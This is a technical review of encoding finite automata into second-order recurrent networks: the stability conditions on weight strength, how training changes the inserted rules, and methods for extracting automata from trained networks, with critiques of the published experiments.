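They stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The limits allow for the worst combination of signals, which an actual string may never produce. But the threshold of H = 4 is exact for their encoding when the only transition into a state on some symbol is a self-loop. With a slightly smaller H, the signal moves towards 0.5 as that symbol repeats.

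None of these proofs includes noise in the neurons. Carrasco and colleagues expect theirs to extend to bounded noise, and they cite earlier work in which sigmoid networks tolerate it. They also cite a proof by Maass and Sontag that such networks cannot recognize some regular languages when the noise is Gaussian, which is unbounded.

### Experiments with random automata

To see how large H must be for a typical automaton, Omlin and Giles encoded a randomly generated automaton with 100 states and two symbols. They varied H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and tested the network on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Performance improved sharply as H rose from 5 to 6, and the network made no errors when H was above 6.3.

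The worst-case bound in the 1994 report gave 10.4 for this automaton. Correcting its slip about net inputs raises the formula's result for 100 states only from about 10.5 to 10.7. The formula also makes a larger error by adding up 100 signals, each at the low fixed point of an isolated neuron, and ignoring how these signals raise one another. Including this effect gives the 16.9 in the table above. The companion paper predicts 13.8 for what appears to be the same automaton, so the gap between theory and experiment depends a good deal on which bound one uses.

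In the companion paper, Omlin and Giles also compared automata of different sizes. For each of three random automata, they used test sets of 1,000 strings with lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000.

| States | No errors on the longest strings above |
|---|---|
| 10 | H = 6.0 |
| 100 | H = 6.2 |
| 1,000 | H = 6.1 |

A hundredfold increase in size made almost no difference to the required strength. Omlin and Giles attribute this to the structure of random automata, in which few transitions enter a typical state. The average is one per symbol, whatever the automaton's size. The values are also close to the 6.0 needed for the modulo-3 counter and the 6.1 for state A in the example, neither of which depends on having many states. The response neuron may benefit too, because the leftovers of accepting and rejecting states partly cancel when both kinds are common.

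To produce the growth in H that the theory predicts, the researchers took ten random automata with 100 states and chose one accepting state in each. They redirected transitions on the symbol 0 to that state, in steps of 5 per cent of all states, and recorded the smallest H at which the network classified 100 strings of 100 symbols correctly. The required H generally rose until about 75 per cent of the states led to the chosen one. It then fell because the automaton was becoming degenerate and because so many states led to acceptance that their leftover signals helped the response neuron.

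These tests support a value slightly above 6 for ordinary automata, but they don't prove that it works for all strings. The first comparison used only one automaton of each size. Random binary strings also contain few long runs of one symbol. The longest run in a million random symbols is typically about twenty, and the slow failures described above may need a longer one. The tests also checked only accept-or-reject answers, so they could have missed cases like 00011111, where the network loses its state but still answers correctly.

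In the companion paper, Omlin and Giles add that a value of about 6 also seems to occur in trained networks, for weights that move a neuron from one stable output to the other. They cite a personal communication from Peter Tino and offer no data of their own.

### Random free weights

A network that is about to be trained has random free weights where the theorem so far has zeros. Omlin and Giles extend the analysis to a fully connected network whose free weights lie anywhere between −W and W, with W smaller than H. Free weights do more damage than leftovers because some of them multiply high signals. At each step, a neuron that should stay low can receive up to W from the current state's neuron and another W from the response neuron. In the worst case its net input is

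−H/2 + 2Wg + Hdf + W(n − d − 1)f.

The third term comes from leftover signals passing through programmed weights, and the fourth from leftover signals passing through free ones. For the example, with n = 4 and d = 3, this expression allows a stable low signal only if W is below about 0.12 at H = 9, 0.32 at H = 10, or 0.72 at H = 12. At H = 8 it allows no random weights, although the actual network can tolerate some.

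High signals need a similar margin, since free weights can be negative and pull a rising neuron down. The journal paper's estimate for this case is slightly too optimistic because it includes helpful residual signals from d − 1 other states, which a state with only one incoming transition doesn't receive.

Omlin and Giles calculated the largest permissible W for networks with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states. This limit grows with H and shrinks as the network gets larger, because more random weights then act on each neuron. Their conditions had solutions only for d up to 5 with ten states and up to 4 with the larger sizes, so the guarantee does not cover automata in which more transitions enter one state.

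Within these limits, the theorem holds for every draw of the free weights, even one where they all push in the harmful direction. Random weights of both signs would usually cancel to some extent, so a typical network probably tolerates more. In the 1994 report, Omlin and Giles left open how likely a network is to follow its automaton when it violates the conditions. They also conjectured that, for an arbitrary distribution of the free weights, the network and the automaton accept different languages whenever a condition fails. That can't be true of every draw, because the example network with its free weights at zero follows its automaton at H = 8, below the worst-case threshold of 8.36.

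Before training, the guarantee covers a network that contains the whole automaton, with no spare neurons, a large enough H and a small enough W. It does not cover partial insertion, because a large H cannot make up for missing rules. An inserted rule keeps its effect when its source neuron is high and the free weights are small, but the theorem does not extend this result to whole strings.

Omlin and Giles call their result a proof of existence and do not claim that a network can learn such a solution. The proof also doesn't cover a network that starts from such a solution and then trains further, because it assumes programmed weights of exactly +H or −H and biases of exactly −H/2, and the first gradient update can change all of them.

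## What gradient descent does to a network with inserted rules

For a string of T symbols, the derivatives that real-time recurrent learning carries forward add up to this change in a single weight, programmed or free:

ΔW_ijk = α (target − S_0(T)) · Σ_t E_i(t+1) h′_i(t+1) S_j(t) I_k(t)

Here h′_i(t+1) is the slope of the logistic function, which equals S_i(1 − S_i) at the neuron's new output. E_i(t+1) is the effect that a small change in that output would have on the response neuron at the end of the string. After the last symbol, E is 1 for the response neuron and 0 for all the others. Its earlier values follow from a recursion that runs backwards through the string:

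E_j(t) = Σ_ik E_i(t+1) h′_i(t+1) W_ijk I_k(t)

### Which weights a string changes

Every term in the sum for W_ijk contains the product S_j I_k, which also appears in the rule for state q_j and symbol a_k. A string therefore changes this weight mainly at the steps where the network is in q_j and reads a_k.

This locality is exact for symbols. In the example network, training on a string without 1s changes none of the 25 weights for the symbol 1. Locality for states depends on how well the network separates them. At H = 8, a settled high signal is about 46 times as large as a low one, so weights out of the current state receive nearly all of the change. At H = 5, it is only about 6 times as large. An untrained network with weights and biases near zero has no locality for states, because every neuron outputs about 0.5, so each state neuron contributes equally to every step. Inserted rules give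 the network distinct states from the start of training.

Bias updates are never local. They have the same form, but with 1 in place of S_j I_k, so the biases change at every step regardless of the state and the symbol. The response neuron causes a similar problem. It is high whenever the current state accepts, so its outgoing weights change along with those of the state neuron.

Both effects appear in the network that contains only the chain of transitions on 0 from A to D. Let H be 8, every bias −4 and every free weight zero. This network wrongly rejects the string 1. Training on that string raises W(S_0, A, 1), the missing verdict for A, but it also raises the bias of S_0 and W(S_0, S_0, 1) by the same amount. The net input of S_0 has to rise by 4, and each of the three supplies a third of that. The bias rises to about −2.7, which pushes the network toward accepting after any state and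 symbol.

Locality also fails because the E terms connect a mistake at the end of a string to all the steps before it. The faulty automaton, in which D goes to A on a 1, illustrates this effect. With H = 8 and zero free weights, the network accepts both 0001 and 00011 with an output of 0.984, although it should reject them. The table gives the first change to five weights, in multiples of the learning rate α. These numbers are calculated from the equations above, not taken from a reported experiment.

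| Weight | Part of | Change from 0001 | Change from 00011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(S_0, D, 1) | false rule, verdict | −0.0148 | almost 0 |
| W(A, D, 1) | false rule, next state | 0 | −0.0018 |
| W(D, D, 1) | false rule, old state off | 0 | almost 0 |
| W(D, C, 0) | correct rule, C on 0 to D | −0.0021 | −0.0003 |
| W(S_0, A, 1) | correct rule, verdict for A on 1 | −0.0002 | −0.0149 |

The false step comes last in 0001, and gradient descent mostly changes the false verdict. The response neuron computes the verdict from the old state, so the new state does not affect the answer to this string, and the two weights that take the network from D to A do not change. Training on strings of up to four symbols could therefore teach the network to reject 0001 while still accepting 00011.

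In 00011, the false step is one symbol from the end. The last step is a 1 in state A, which should lead to acceptance. The weight for that step, W(S_0, A, 1), is correct, but it changes about eight times as much as the weight that led the network into A. Other strings have to reverse this change. If W(S_0, A, 1) falls far enough, the network starts to reject 1 and 11, and the resulting errors raise the weight again. As long as the network accepts those strings with an output near 0.984, each of them offsets only about a sixtieth of the change from 00011. The short strings in Omlin and Giles's first working set are also useful because they include direct evidence of what a 1 in state A should do.

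W(D, D, 1), the weight of −H that switches the old state off, barely moves because it keeps the net input of D near −12 after the false step, where the logistic function is almost flat. Training on 00010 moves the weight in the right direction, but only by about a millionth of α, roughly 2,000 times less than it moves W(A, D, 1). Training from this starting point is therefore unlikely to restore the rule "D on 1 goes to D" in the form the encoding would have given it.

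Gradient descent can remove the error more easily by lowering W(S_0, D, 1) and W(A, D, 1). Once both have fallen far enough, a 1 in state D leaves every neuron low, and the network rejects the string whatever follows. This gives the right answers only because every string that reaches D should be rejected. If the correct next state could still lead to acceptance, training would have to make some neuron or pattern of neurons represent that state.

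### The conflict in choosing H

A mistake may also show up many symbols after the faulty step. Suppose the automaton remains in one state during this time, so that the state's neuron feeds itself through a weight of +H. Each step back through this self-loop multiplies the error signal E by

H h′ = Hφ(1 − φ),

where φ is the neuron's output at its fixed point. The table shows how this factor depends on H. It also gives the slope h′ of a neuron that one exact high signal has just switched on, which limits how fast training can change the weights into it. These values too are derived from the equations rather than measured.

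| H | Slope after switching on | Factor per step | Factor after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.39 | 0.00009 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |

The signal keeps its full size only at H = 4, where the neuron cannot hold a state. Even there, the factor approaches 1 only as the output slowly fades to 0.5, and the product of these factors over the first ten symbols is about 0.04.

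The conflict is unavoidable in this design because the factor is also the slope of the neuron's map at its fixed point, and that slope must be below 1 for a state to be stable. The error signal measures how a small disturbance affects the final answer, so it shrinks at the same rate as the disturbance. A network that reliably damps noise in its state therefore also loses the information used in training to correct an early step.

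Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi proved a general version of this in 1994, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult*. If a recurrent network stores information robustly in their sense, so that moderate noise cannot erase it, the derivatives with respect to its earlier states shrink exponentially with time, and the most recent inputs dominate the gradient. A chapter by Hochreiter, Bengio and colleagues in *A Field Guide to Dynamical Recurrent Networks*, edited by Kolen and Kremer in 2001, treats the problem as a dilemma, because avoiding the decay of the gradient prevents long-term storage.

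Inserting a correct rule removes the need to learn a long-term dependency that gradient descent might never find. But the same stability makes a wrong rule hard to correct, and increasingly so as H grows. Strong rules change slowly even on short strings, because between H = 4 and H = 8 the slope in the second column falls by a factor of six while the change needed to correct a wrong weight doubles.

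The decay over long strings matters more for some languages than for others. For any two states of the example automaton, some string of at most two symbols is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a suitable short string can reveal any wrong next state before the error signal has shrunk much. In a language whose twenty-first symbol must repeat the first, a mistake in storing the first symbol can't be detected until twenty steps later. At H = 8, the error signal shrinks to less than a trillionth of its size as it is propagated back over those steps.

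Inserted rules compare better with ordinary starting weights than the table suggests. A connection with a weight of 0.1 multiplies the error signal by at most 0.025, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25. At the fixed point, an inserted weight of 8 multiplies it by about 0.17, and a weight of 5 by 0.62. A moderate H can therefore carry error signals further back than small random weights do, at least along the path that the rules describe.

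No single H is best for every case. In tests by Omlin and Giles, a value a little above 6 kept the states of typical random automata distinct, but someone who doubts the rules has reason to choose a lower value and accept less stable states at the start. In *Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Snyders and Omlin (2001) proposed a way to choose H from the training problem. As H increases, all the programmed weights and biases grow together along a straight line in weight space, and their method uses the gradient in this direction. On known benchmark problems, it cut training time by an average of 30 per cent compared with choosing H at random, with nearly perfect average generalization. The baseline networks also contained an inserted automaton, so the 30 per cent reduction reflects the choice of H rather than the presence of rules.

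### How much inserted rules shortened training

The 1992 experiments tested whether rules help at all. Omlin and Giles reported at ICML that weak hints "seem to improve" convergence time, the amount of training a network needs before it meets the stopping criterion, by an order of magnitude. Giles and Omlin made a stronger claim in their workshop paper. They inserted different amounts of partial knowledge about simple grammars and reported gains of "orders of magnitude", even with only a small fraction of the transitions in place, with no apparent loss in generalization.

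These abstracts report the gains but not the automata, the values of H, the number of runs or the number of epochs, and the abstract of the 1993 journal article by Giles and Omlin adds no figures. They support a large speed-up on small problems but do not show how much it varied between runs, and training from random weights can vary a great deal. If networks without rules fail to converge more often, an average that leaves out the failures understates the benefit of the rules.

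"Weak" could mean a small H or rules that reveal little about the language. If it means a small H, the result fits the calculation above. A weight of H = 2 is too small to hold a state, but it can multiply an error signal by up to 0.5 per step, twenty times as much as a random weight of 0.1. A weak hint could then speed up training by letting the error signal reach earlier steps, without enforcing the transition it encodes. An experiment that inserted the same transitions at several strengths, including some below 4, could separate this effect from the benefit of the information in the transitions.

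In their later paper in the *Journal of the ACM*, Omlin and Giles describe the improvement as "proportional" to the amount of prior knowledge. The quotation marks are theirs, and they probably mean only that more knowledge gave a larger gain. The relation can't be strictly linear if the gain is the factor by which training becomes shorter, because a complete and correct automaton with a large enough H needs no training, and so the factor grows without limit as the inserted knowledge approaches completeness.

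The transitions are also not equally useful, because a connected chain of rules works before training and an isolated rule does not. Two experiments that each insert three of the eight transitions could therefore have very different training times, and counting the rules would not show the difference between them.

Training speed is also hard to interpret when the automata are small, because many different settings of the weights may reproduce them. Kolen and Kremer include a chapter on random guessing, which draws complete sets of weights until one works, and Tomita's languages are among its test problems. Training times with and without inserted rules would be easier to interpret if random guessing were included as a baseline.

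Researchers found a similar benefit in networks with an external stack. These networks can store symbols and retrieve them in reverse order, so they can recognize nested brackets and other patterns beyond the regular languages. In *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*, Das, Giles and Sun (1992) observe that, in practice, learning a nontrivial language of this class often required prior knowledge. Their network learned simple bracket languages from examples alone, but this took a lot of computation.

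More than 25 years later, *The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (2019) again reported that inserting grammar rules shortened convergence time by an order of magnitude, and that it improved generalization in some cases. For correctly nested strings with two kinds of brackets, the rules were critical for both convergence and generalization. This matters more than shorter training time because it concerns whether the network learns the task at all. Giles also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent replication.

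### A smaller gain in an Elman network

In the 1998 conference paper *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues report a much weaker effect. They trained Elman networks, which are first-order recurrent networks that feed their hidden layer back at the next step, to predict the next word category in a text from a first-year school reader. The text had 106 short sentences and ten categories, including noun, verb and sentence boundary.

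Counts of adjacent pairs showed that nouns and sentence boundaries had the highest predictive rate, so Schellhammer and colleagues used these two inputs to initialize a network with 11 hidden neurons. They started all the weights between −0.1 and 0.1, then gave some of the links from the noun and boundary inputs to the hidden neurons a weight of +4.0. In separate trials, they set 0, 1, 5, 8 or 11 links from each input this way and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. With the preset links, the error fell slightly faster in the early epochs, most of all with 5 or 8 links. They expected longer training to remove any effect of the initial bias.

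The content of the hints probably explains much of the difference from the results of Omlin and Giles. A link of +4.0 makes a hidden neuron respond strongly to a noun, but the network still had to learn the next state and the prediction from random weights. An inserted transition specifies both the next state and the output.

The knowledge was also easy to learn from the data. The Elman network received an error after every word instead of one label for a whole string. Statistics of adjacent pairs alone could predict 48 per cent of the categories, and an ordinary network with nine hidden neurons eventually predicted 69 per cent. Training from random weights evidently picked up patterns at least as informative as those behind the hint. In an automaton, by contrast, a missing transition may come several steps before the only label, and the error signal is weakest that far back.

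The overlap between the set links may explain why 11 per input was not the best choice. With 11, a noun and a sentence boundary both drive every hidden neuron to about 0.98, so the hidden layer responds almost identically to the two inputs that the hint was meant to emphasize. Schellhammer and colleagues gave the two inputs separate hidden neurons when they set five links for each, and with eight, each input still had three neurons that the other did not drive.

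The measurements also differ. Omlin and Giles reported the time to reach a criterion on a task with an exact solution. Schellhammer and colleagues compared error curves on a text that even a model using the three preceding categories predicted correctly only 72 per cent of the time. The same head start can look larger in training time than in an error curve. Schellhammer and colleagues also plotted only one curve for each number of links and reported no repeated runs, so chance differences in the starting weights may account for part of the small effect.

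## Extracting an automaton from the trained network

After training, the weights alone no longer show which transitions the network follows, so Omlin and Giles run the network and build an automaton from its activations. They had observed that these activations cluster, and they assume that each cluster corresponds to a state.

### The search through the cells

In their 1996 paper on extraction, Omlin and Giles proceed as follows:

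1. Divide the output range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, where q is the quantization level. This cuts the space of possible outputs into q^N cells.
2. Put the network in its initial state. The cell that contains it becomes the automaton's start state.
3. Feed in each symbol of the alphabet from there and see which cell the network enters. If the cell is new, make it a state and store the exact activations with which the network entered it. If the cell is already a state, record only the transition.
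4. Do the same from the stored activations of every new state, in order of discovery, until no symbol leads to a new cell.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the response neuron's stored output is above 0.5.
6. Minimize the automaton by merging states that give the same verdict on every possible continuation.

Many activation vectors can fall into one cell, and two of them may go to different cells on the same symbol. The search ignores this possibility because it continues only from the first vector to reach each cell. This guarantees a deterministic automaton, as Jacobsson (2006) points out in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the field. The automaton is also complete, since the search tries every symbol in every state.

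The number of cells grows quickly, with eight neurons and q = 10 giving 100 million. But the search stops wherever it reaches a cell it has already visited, so it usually explores very few cells.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with a network of two state neurons and q = 3, which divides the square of possible outputs into nine cells. The network starts in cell 1, which accepts. On a 1 it stays there, and on a 0 it moves to cell 2. (The printed description swaps these two symbols, but the automaton would then wrongly accept 000.) From cell 2, a 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 to cell 4. All four cells accept, as they should after the empty string, 0, 00 and 01. The string 000 should be rejected, so it has to lead to a new cell. The search finds two more cells, 5 and 6, after which every transition leads to a known cell, so it never reaches the other three.

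Minimization reduces these six states to the four states A, B, C and D of the automaton for strings without 000. For example, cell 4 merges with cell 1 because the same continuations are acceptable after 01 as at the start.

### Choosing the number of intervals

Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network. If the cells are too large, states that should behave differently share a cell, and the first vector to reach that cell determines the transitions for all of them. With q = 1, there is only one cell, so the automaton accepts either every string or none.

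Smaller cells split a state into several. In the network that contains all eight rules of the example at H = 8, the search with q = 2 finds four cells, one for each state. With q = 50, the strings 000 and 0000 reach different cells, although both belong to state D, because the leftover output of the neuron for B falls from 0.021 to 0.017 and crosses the boundary at 0.02. Minimization removes such duplicates only if they behave identically.

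Several values of q may give a consistent automaton, one that classifies every training string correctly. In one example from Omlin and Giles, the automata for q = 3, 6 and 8 were all consistent with 1,000 training strings, but only the q = 3 automaton was the one that had generated them. The other two misclassified some new strings.

Omlin and Giles could have used a separate set of test strings to choose among the extracted automata, but they preferred to train on all the labelled strings. Instead, they try q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first consistent automaton. In all their experiments this was also the one with the fewest states. They justify the rule by Occam's razor and suspect that larger automata overfit the training strings. They conjecture that the smallest consistent automaton is the best model of the unknown language, and they have no proof that the search always finds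 a consistent one.

Increasing q can also show, without test strings, how well a network has learned. As Jacobsson recounts, Omlin, Giles and Miller proposed in 1992 that if the minimized automata stay the same as q increases, the network probably generalizes well.

### The ten-state experiment

To compare extracted automata with their networks, Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton and took 1,000 strings, alternating between ones it accepts and ones it rejects and starting with the shortest. They trained 25 networks on all 1,000 strings and another 25 on each of four smaller sets, made up of the first 700, 300, 100 and 50 strings. The networks contained no inserted rules, and each had eight state neurons, too few to assign one to each of the automaton's states.

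The researchers then extracted automata with q from 2 to 10 and discarded the inconsistent ones. The table gives average error rates as percentages, first on all strings of up to 15 symbols and then on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. "Smallest" means the smallest consistent automaton from each network, and "others" means the remaining consistent ones.

| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Smallest, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Smallest, 1,000 symbols | Others, 1,000 symbols |
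|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
| 700 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 7.68 | 0.92 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 9.74 | 3.21 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 100 | 38.09 | 38.19 | 47.47 | 37.38 | 40.82 |
| 50 | 57.96 | 39.53 | 60.24 | 41.70 | 40.97 |

With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59 per cent of the longest strings, while the smallest automata extracted from them misclassified only 0.02 per cent. With 300 training strings, the automata still made fewer than half as many errors as the networks. With 50 or 100, neither had learned the language.

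The paper's conclusion that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed the trained network" is slightly too strong. With 100 training strings, the two did equally well on short strings. With 50, the other automata did marginally better than the smallest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results also come from a single random automaton.

The last column helps to explain the improvement. When the networks were trained on at least 300 strings, automata extracted with finer partitions erred almost as often on the longest strings as the networks did. Turning a network into an automaton was therefore not enough to remove its errors, and most of the improvement came from using a coarse partition.

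### An automaton that is better than its network

The example network shows how a coarse partition can hide errors. Suppose the network contains all eight rules but H is only 5. On the string 00100100100, leftover signals build up with each pair of 0s, and the response neuron ends at about 0.44. The network wrongly rejects the string, which does not contain 000.

Extraction with q = 2 nevertheless gives the correct four-state automaton. The search reaches D through the string 000, tries one more symbol from there and stops, so it never follows the network for more than four symbols. Each time it returns to a known cell, it drops whatever leftover signals have built up and continues, if at all, from the stored vector. With q = 10, some of the drift becomes visible. The first 1 after 000 raises the output of the neuron for A from 0.05 to 0.16, which puts the network in a new cell, and the search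 goes on from there. (These figures follow from the network equation and do not come from a reported experiment.)

An automaton that outperforms its network is not an exact description of it, because the two disagree on every string that the automaton gets right and the network gets wrong. In the ten-state experiment, the networks trained on 1,000 strings must therefore have disagreed with their smallest automata on at least 4.5 per cent of the longest strings on average. For networks trained on 300 strings, the minimum was 13.5 per cent.

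Similar error rates don't guarantee agreement either. With 100 training strings, the networks and the smallest automata both erred on about 38 per cent of the short strings. They could have disagreed on as many as 76 per cent if they never erred on the same string.

An extracted automaton's accuracy is its agreement with the true language, and its fidelity is its agreement with the network. Jacobsson found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most researchers had worked with successful networks, for which the two measures nearly coincide. If a network performs badly, a faithful automaton must be inaccurate because it reproduces the network's mistakes.

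Whether to judge the automaton by accuracy or fidelity depends on the purpose. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants an automaton that describes the language. Fidelity is needed to explain or verify the network, or to compare extracted rules with inserted ones and find out how training changed them. The automaton may contain a correct transition that the network follows for the first few symbols but not later.

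### Kolen's objection

A recurrent network may not have discrete states to extract at all. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extraction methods can return illusory finite-state descriptions.

His first argument starts from automata theory, where two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. In some networks, nearby activations move apart exponentially, so no cell meets this condition, however small it is. Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three state neurons whose output depends on whether the first neuron is above or below zero. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. An observer who treats the original ball as one state will see it lead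 to different outputs for no apparent reason.

The second argument concerns the observer's choice of cells. A point moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record alternates between runs of the two symbols, with neighbouring runs differing in length by at most one. The set of such runs for all speeds is a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three cells instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is a still higher class. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the observer's choice of cells determines what kind of machine the system appears to be.

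This second argument is weaker for networks that classify strings. The response neuron's threshold of 0.5 determines which strings the network accepts, so whether some finite automaton accepts exactly the same strings doesn't depend on the choice of cells. The first argument still applies, because a search over a finite number of cells will produce an automaton even if no finite automaton matches the network exactly.

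Kolen accepts that this need not matter to someone who uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network. In the terms used above, he objects to claims of fidelity.

### Testing whether a network is a finite automaton

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, test whether a finite automaton can model a network. They begin with two regions, one for accepted and one for rejected activations. They split a region whenever the same symbol sends its points to different regions, and repeat this until no region needs splitting. They prove that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton models the network exactly. The splitting never stops if the network accepts a language that isn't regular.

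A computer can only carry this out on a grid of points, where the splitting always ends. Blair and Pollack therefore compared a grid of 200 by 200 points with one of 500 by 500. The network is probably a finite automaton if the largest automaton has the same size on both grids, and probably isn't one if the largest automaton is much larger on the finer grid.

One of their networks, with two state neurons and 17 adjustable parameters, learned the no-000 language. After 200 epochs it classified all its training strings correctly, yet the largest machine extracted from it had 2,052 states on the coarse grid and 7,248 on the fine one. At epoch 371, the fine grid still gave machines of up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, after a change of only 0.004 in the weights as a whole, the splitting stopped after three steps with the correct four-state automaton. The network's answers on the training strings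 did not reveal this change, because they had already been correct for more than 150 epochs.

Networks trained on three of the seven Tomita languages showed no sign of becoming finite automata even after 10,000 epochs. In another network, the activations formed no visible clusters, but the analysis still found an automaton with seven states, so visible clusters are not a reliable guide to whether an automaton can be extracted. Blair and Pollack describe their grid results as strong evidence, not proof, and do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks.

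They also cite Casey's 1996 result that if a network robustly models a finite automaton, dividing its outputs into cells will recover that automaton at a fine enough resolution. This answers Kolen's objection for networks that do behave like automata. But the guarantee concerns fine partitions, while Omlin and Giles choose the coarsest one that fits the training strings. Finding a consistent automaton at q = 3 does not by itself show that Casey's condition holds. Das and Mozer avoided much of the difficulty with a training method that lets discrete states form during learning.

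### Clustering instead of equal intervals

Later researchers mostly replaced the equal intervals with clustering methods, which set the boundaries according to where the activations lie. By 2006, Jacobsson had counted eight ways of dividing the activations but found no study that compared them. Many researchers also recorded the network's activations on a set of strings instead of searching cell by cell. This restricts the automaton to situations that occur in the data, but it can produce conflicting transitions. Schellhammer and colleagues resolved these by keeping the most frequent transition.

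In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) combined that rule with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to the nearest of K centres. They trained second-order networks on the seven Tomita languages, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. For each language, they trained ten networks with different random starting activations and extracted an automaton from each network for every K from 3 to 15. On average, 75 per cent of the extractions gave a correct automaton. The rate was 100 per cent for the simplest language and 50 per cent for the hardest, in which every odd run of 1s must be followed by an even run of 0s.

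Many of the failures came from small values of K, because an extraction cannot succeed with fewer clusters than the automaton has states. The 75 per cent figure therefore partly reflects the range of K tested. With K of about 8 or more, the results were much better and varied little between networks.

Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to Kolen, since the random starting activations made little difference. It answers him only partly, because they trained a separate network from each starting point, whereas Kolen's argument concerns nearby activations that move apart inside a single trained network.

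The gap between automaton and network was especially large for the no-000 language. From epoch 40 onwards, the network scored 1.0 on short test strings but less than 0.01 on strings of 200 symbols, where the extracted automaton scored 1.0. The paper labels these figures as errors in its results table and treats them as accuracies in its discussion, but they look like F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted strings that are correct with the share of correct strings that are accepted. A model that accepts every string would have an F1 score of 0.67 on the fifth Tomita language and 0.50 on the sixth, which are exactly the values in the table for failed extractions. Whether the figures are errors, accuracies or F1 scores, the automaton describes its network's behaviour on long strings very poorly.

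Long random strings can also make a wrong automaton look accurate. Only about 6 in 100 million binary strings of 200 symbols avoid 000, so a model of the language of strings without 000 can reject too much and still rarely make an error. Wang and colleagues extracted incorrect automata from two small networks that made no errors on the short test strings. The automata scored 93 and 98 per cent on those strings, but outperformed the networks on longer ones. The researchers attribute this to the share of strings that a model should reject, which grows with length.

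### Asking the network questions

Another approach queries the network instead of examining its activations. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L* to recurrent networks in 2018, with the network as the teacher.

L* asks two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the language, and the network answers by classifying it. The algorithm arranges the answers in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. For the no-000 language, a small table is enough:

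| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four different rows are the states A, B, C and D. The prefix 1 would produce the same row as the empty string, so it leads back to A.

Once the table determines an automaton, L* makes an equivalence query to check whether the automaton accepts exactly the strings the network accepts. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to extend the table. A network can't answer this query exactly because there are infinitely many strings to compare, so in practice the answer is approximate.

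Each counterexample is a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. L* therefore favours fidelity to the network, whereas choosing the smallest consistent automaton favours simplicity. However, L* may also keep adding states to match the network's drift on long strings.

This probably explains the main result of *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024). They compared L* with two clustering methods, k-means and self-organizing maps, on four types of network and ten random starts. On the Tomita languages, automata from both approaches classified new strings about equally well. But for the fifth language, whose smallest automaton has four states, L* produced automata with more than 200 states from some networks, including second-order ones, while clustering mostly produced automata with fewer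 than ten.

The difference was larger when Dave and colleagues stopped training early, once a network passed 85 per cent accuracy on a validation set. L* then failed to extract valid automata from LSTM and GRU networks for two of the languages and gave unstable results for two more. The clustering methods remained relatively stable, especially with second-order networks. On languages of correctly nested brackets, which are not regular, some automata extracted by L* did worse than random guessing.

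The comparison favours clustering in two ways. For each network, Dave and colleagues extracted five automata by clustering and kept the one that did best on the validation set, but they describe no such selection for L*. They also scored the automata on the true language rather than on agreement with the network. A faithful automaton from a network with 85 per cent accuracy should be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and those errors lower its score.

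## Whether the inserted rules survived training

Omlin and Giles checked whether their inserted rules survived by looking for them in the automaton they extracted after training. A rule can also survive in the sense that its programmed weights stay close to their values before training, or that the network still classifies strings as the rule requires. A rule may survive in one of these three senses but not in another.

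### Weights, transitions and answers

A few changes made by hand to the example network show how the three meanings differ. Suppose the network contains all eight transitions at H = 8 and its free weights are zero. The outputs below follow from the network equation.

The main weight of the rule "C on 0 goes to D" is W(D, C, 0). If it drops from 8 to 0, the neuron for D no longer goes high after 000. Instead, every neuron goes low and stays low whatever follows, so the network still rejects every string that contains 000. Extraction with q = 2 still finds four states, with the all-low pattern in place of D, so the transition and the network's answers survive the loss of the weight.

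Now suppose W(D, C, 0) is back at 8 and W(C, B, 0) drops from 8 to 3. After 00, the neuron for C reaches only 0.23. The network still accepts 00, but the signal from C is too weak to switch on the neuron for A when a 1 arrives, and the network rejects 001 with an output of about 0.10. The rule "C on 1 goes to A" fails because the network no longer properly enters C, even though all three of the rule's own weights are exactly as inserted.

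In the network with H = 5, the weights and the extracted transitions are all correct, yet leftover signals make it reject 00100100100.

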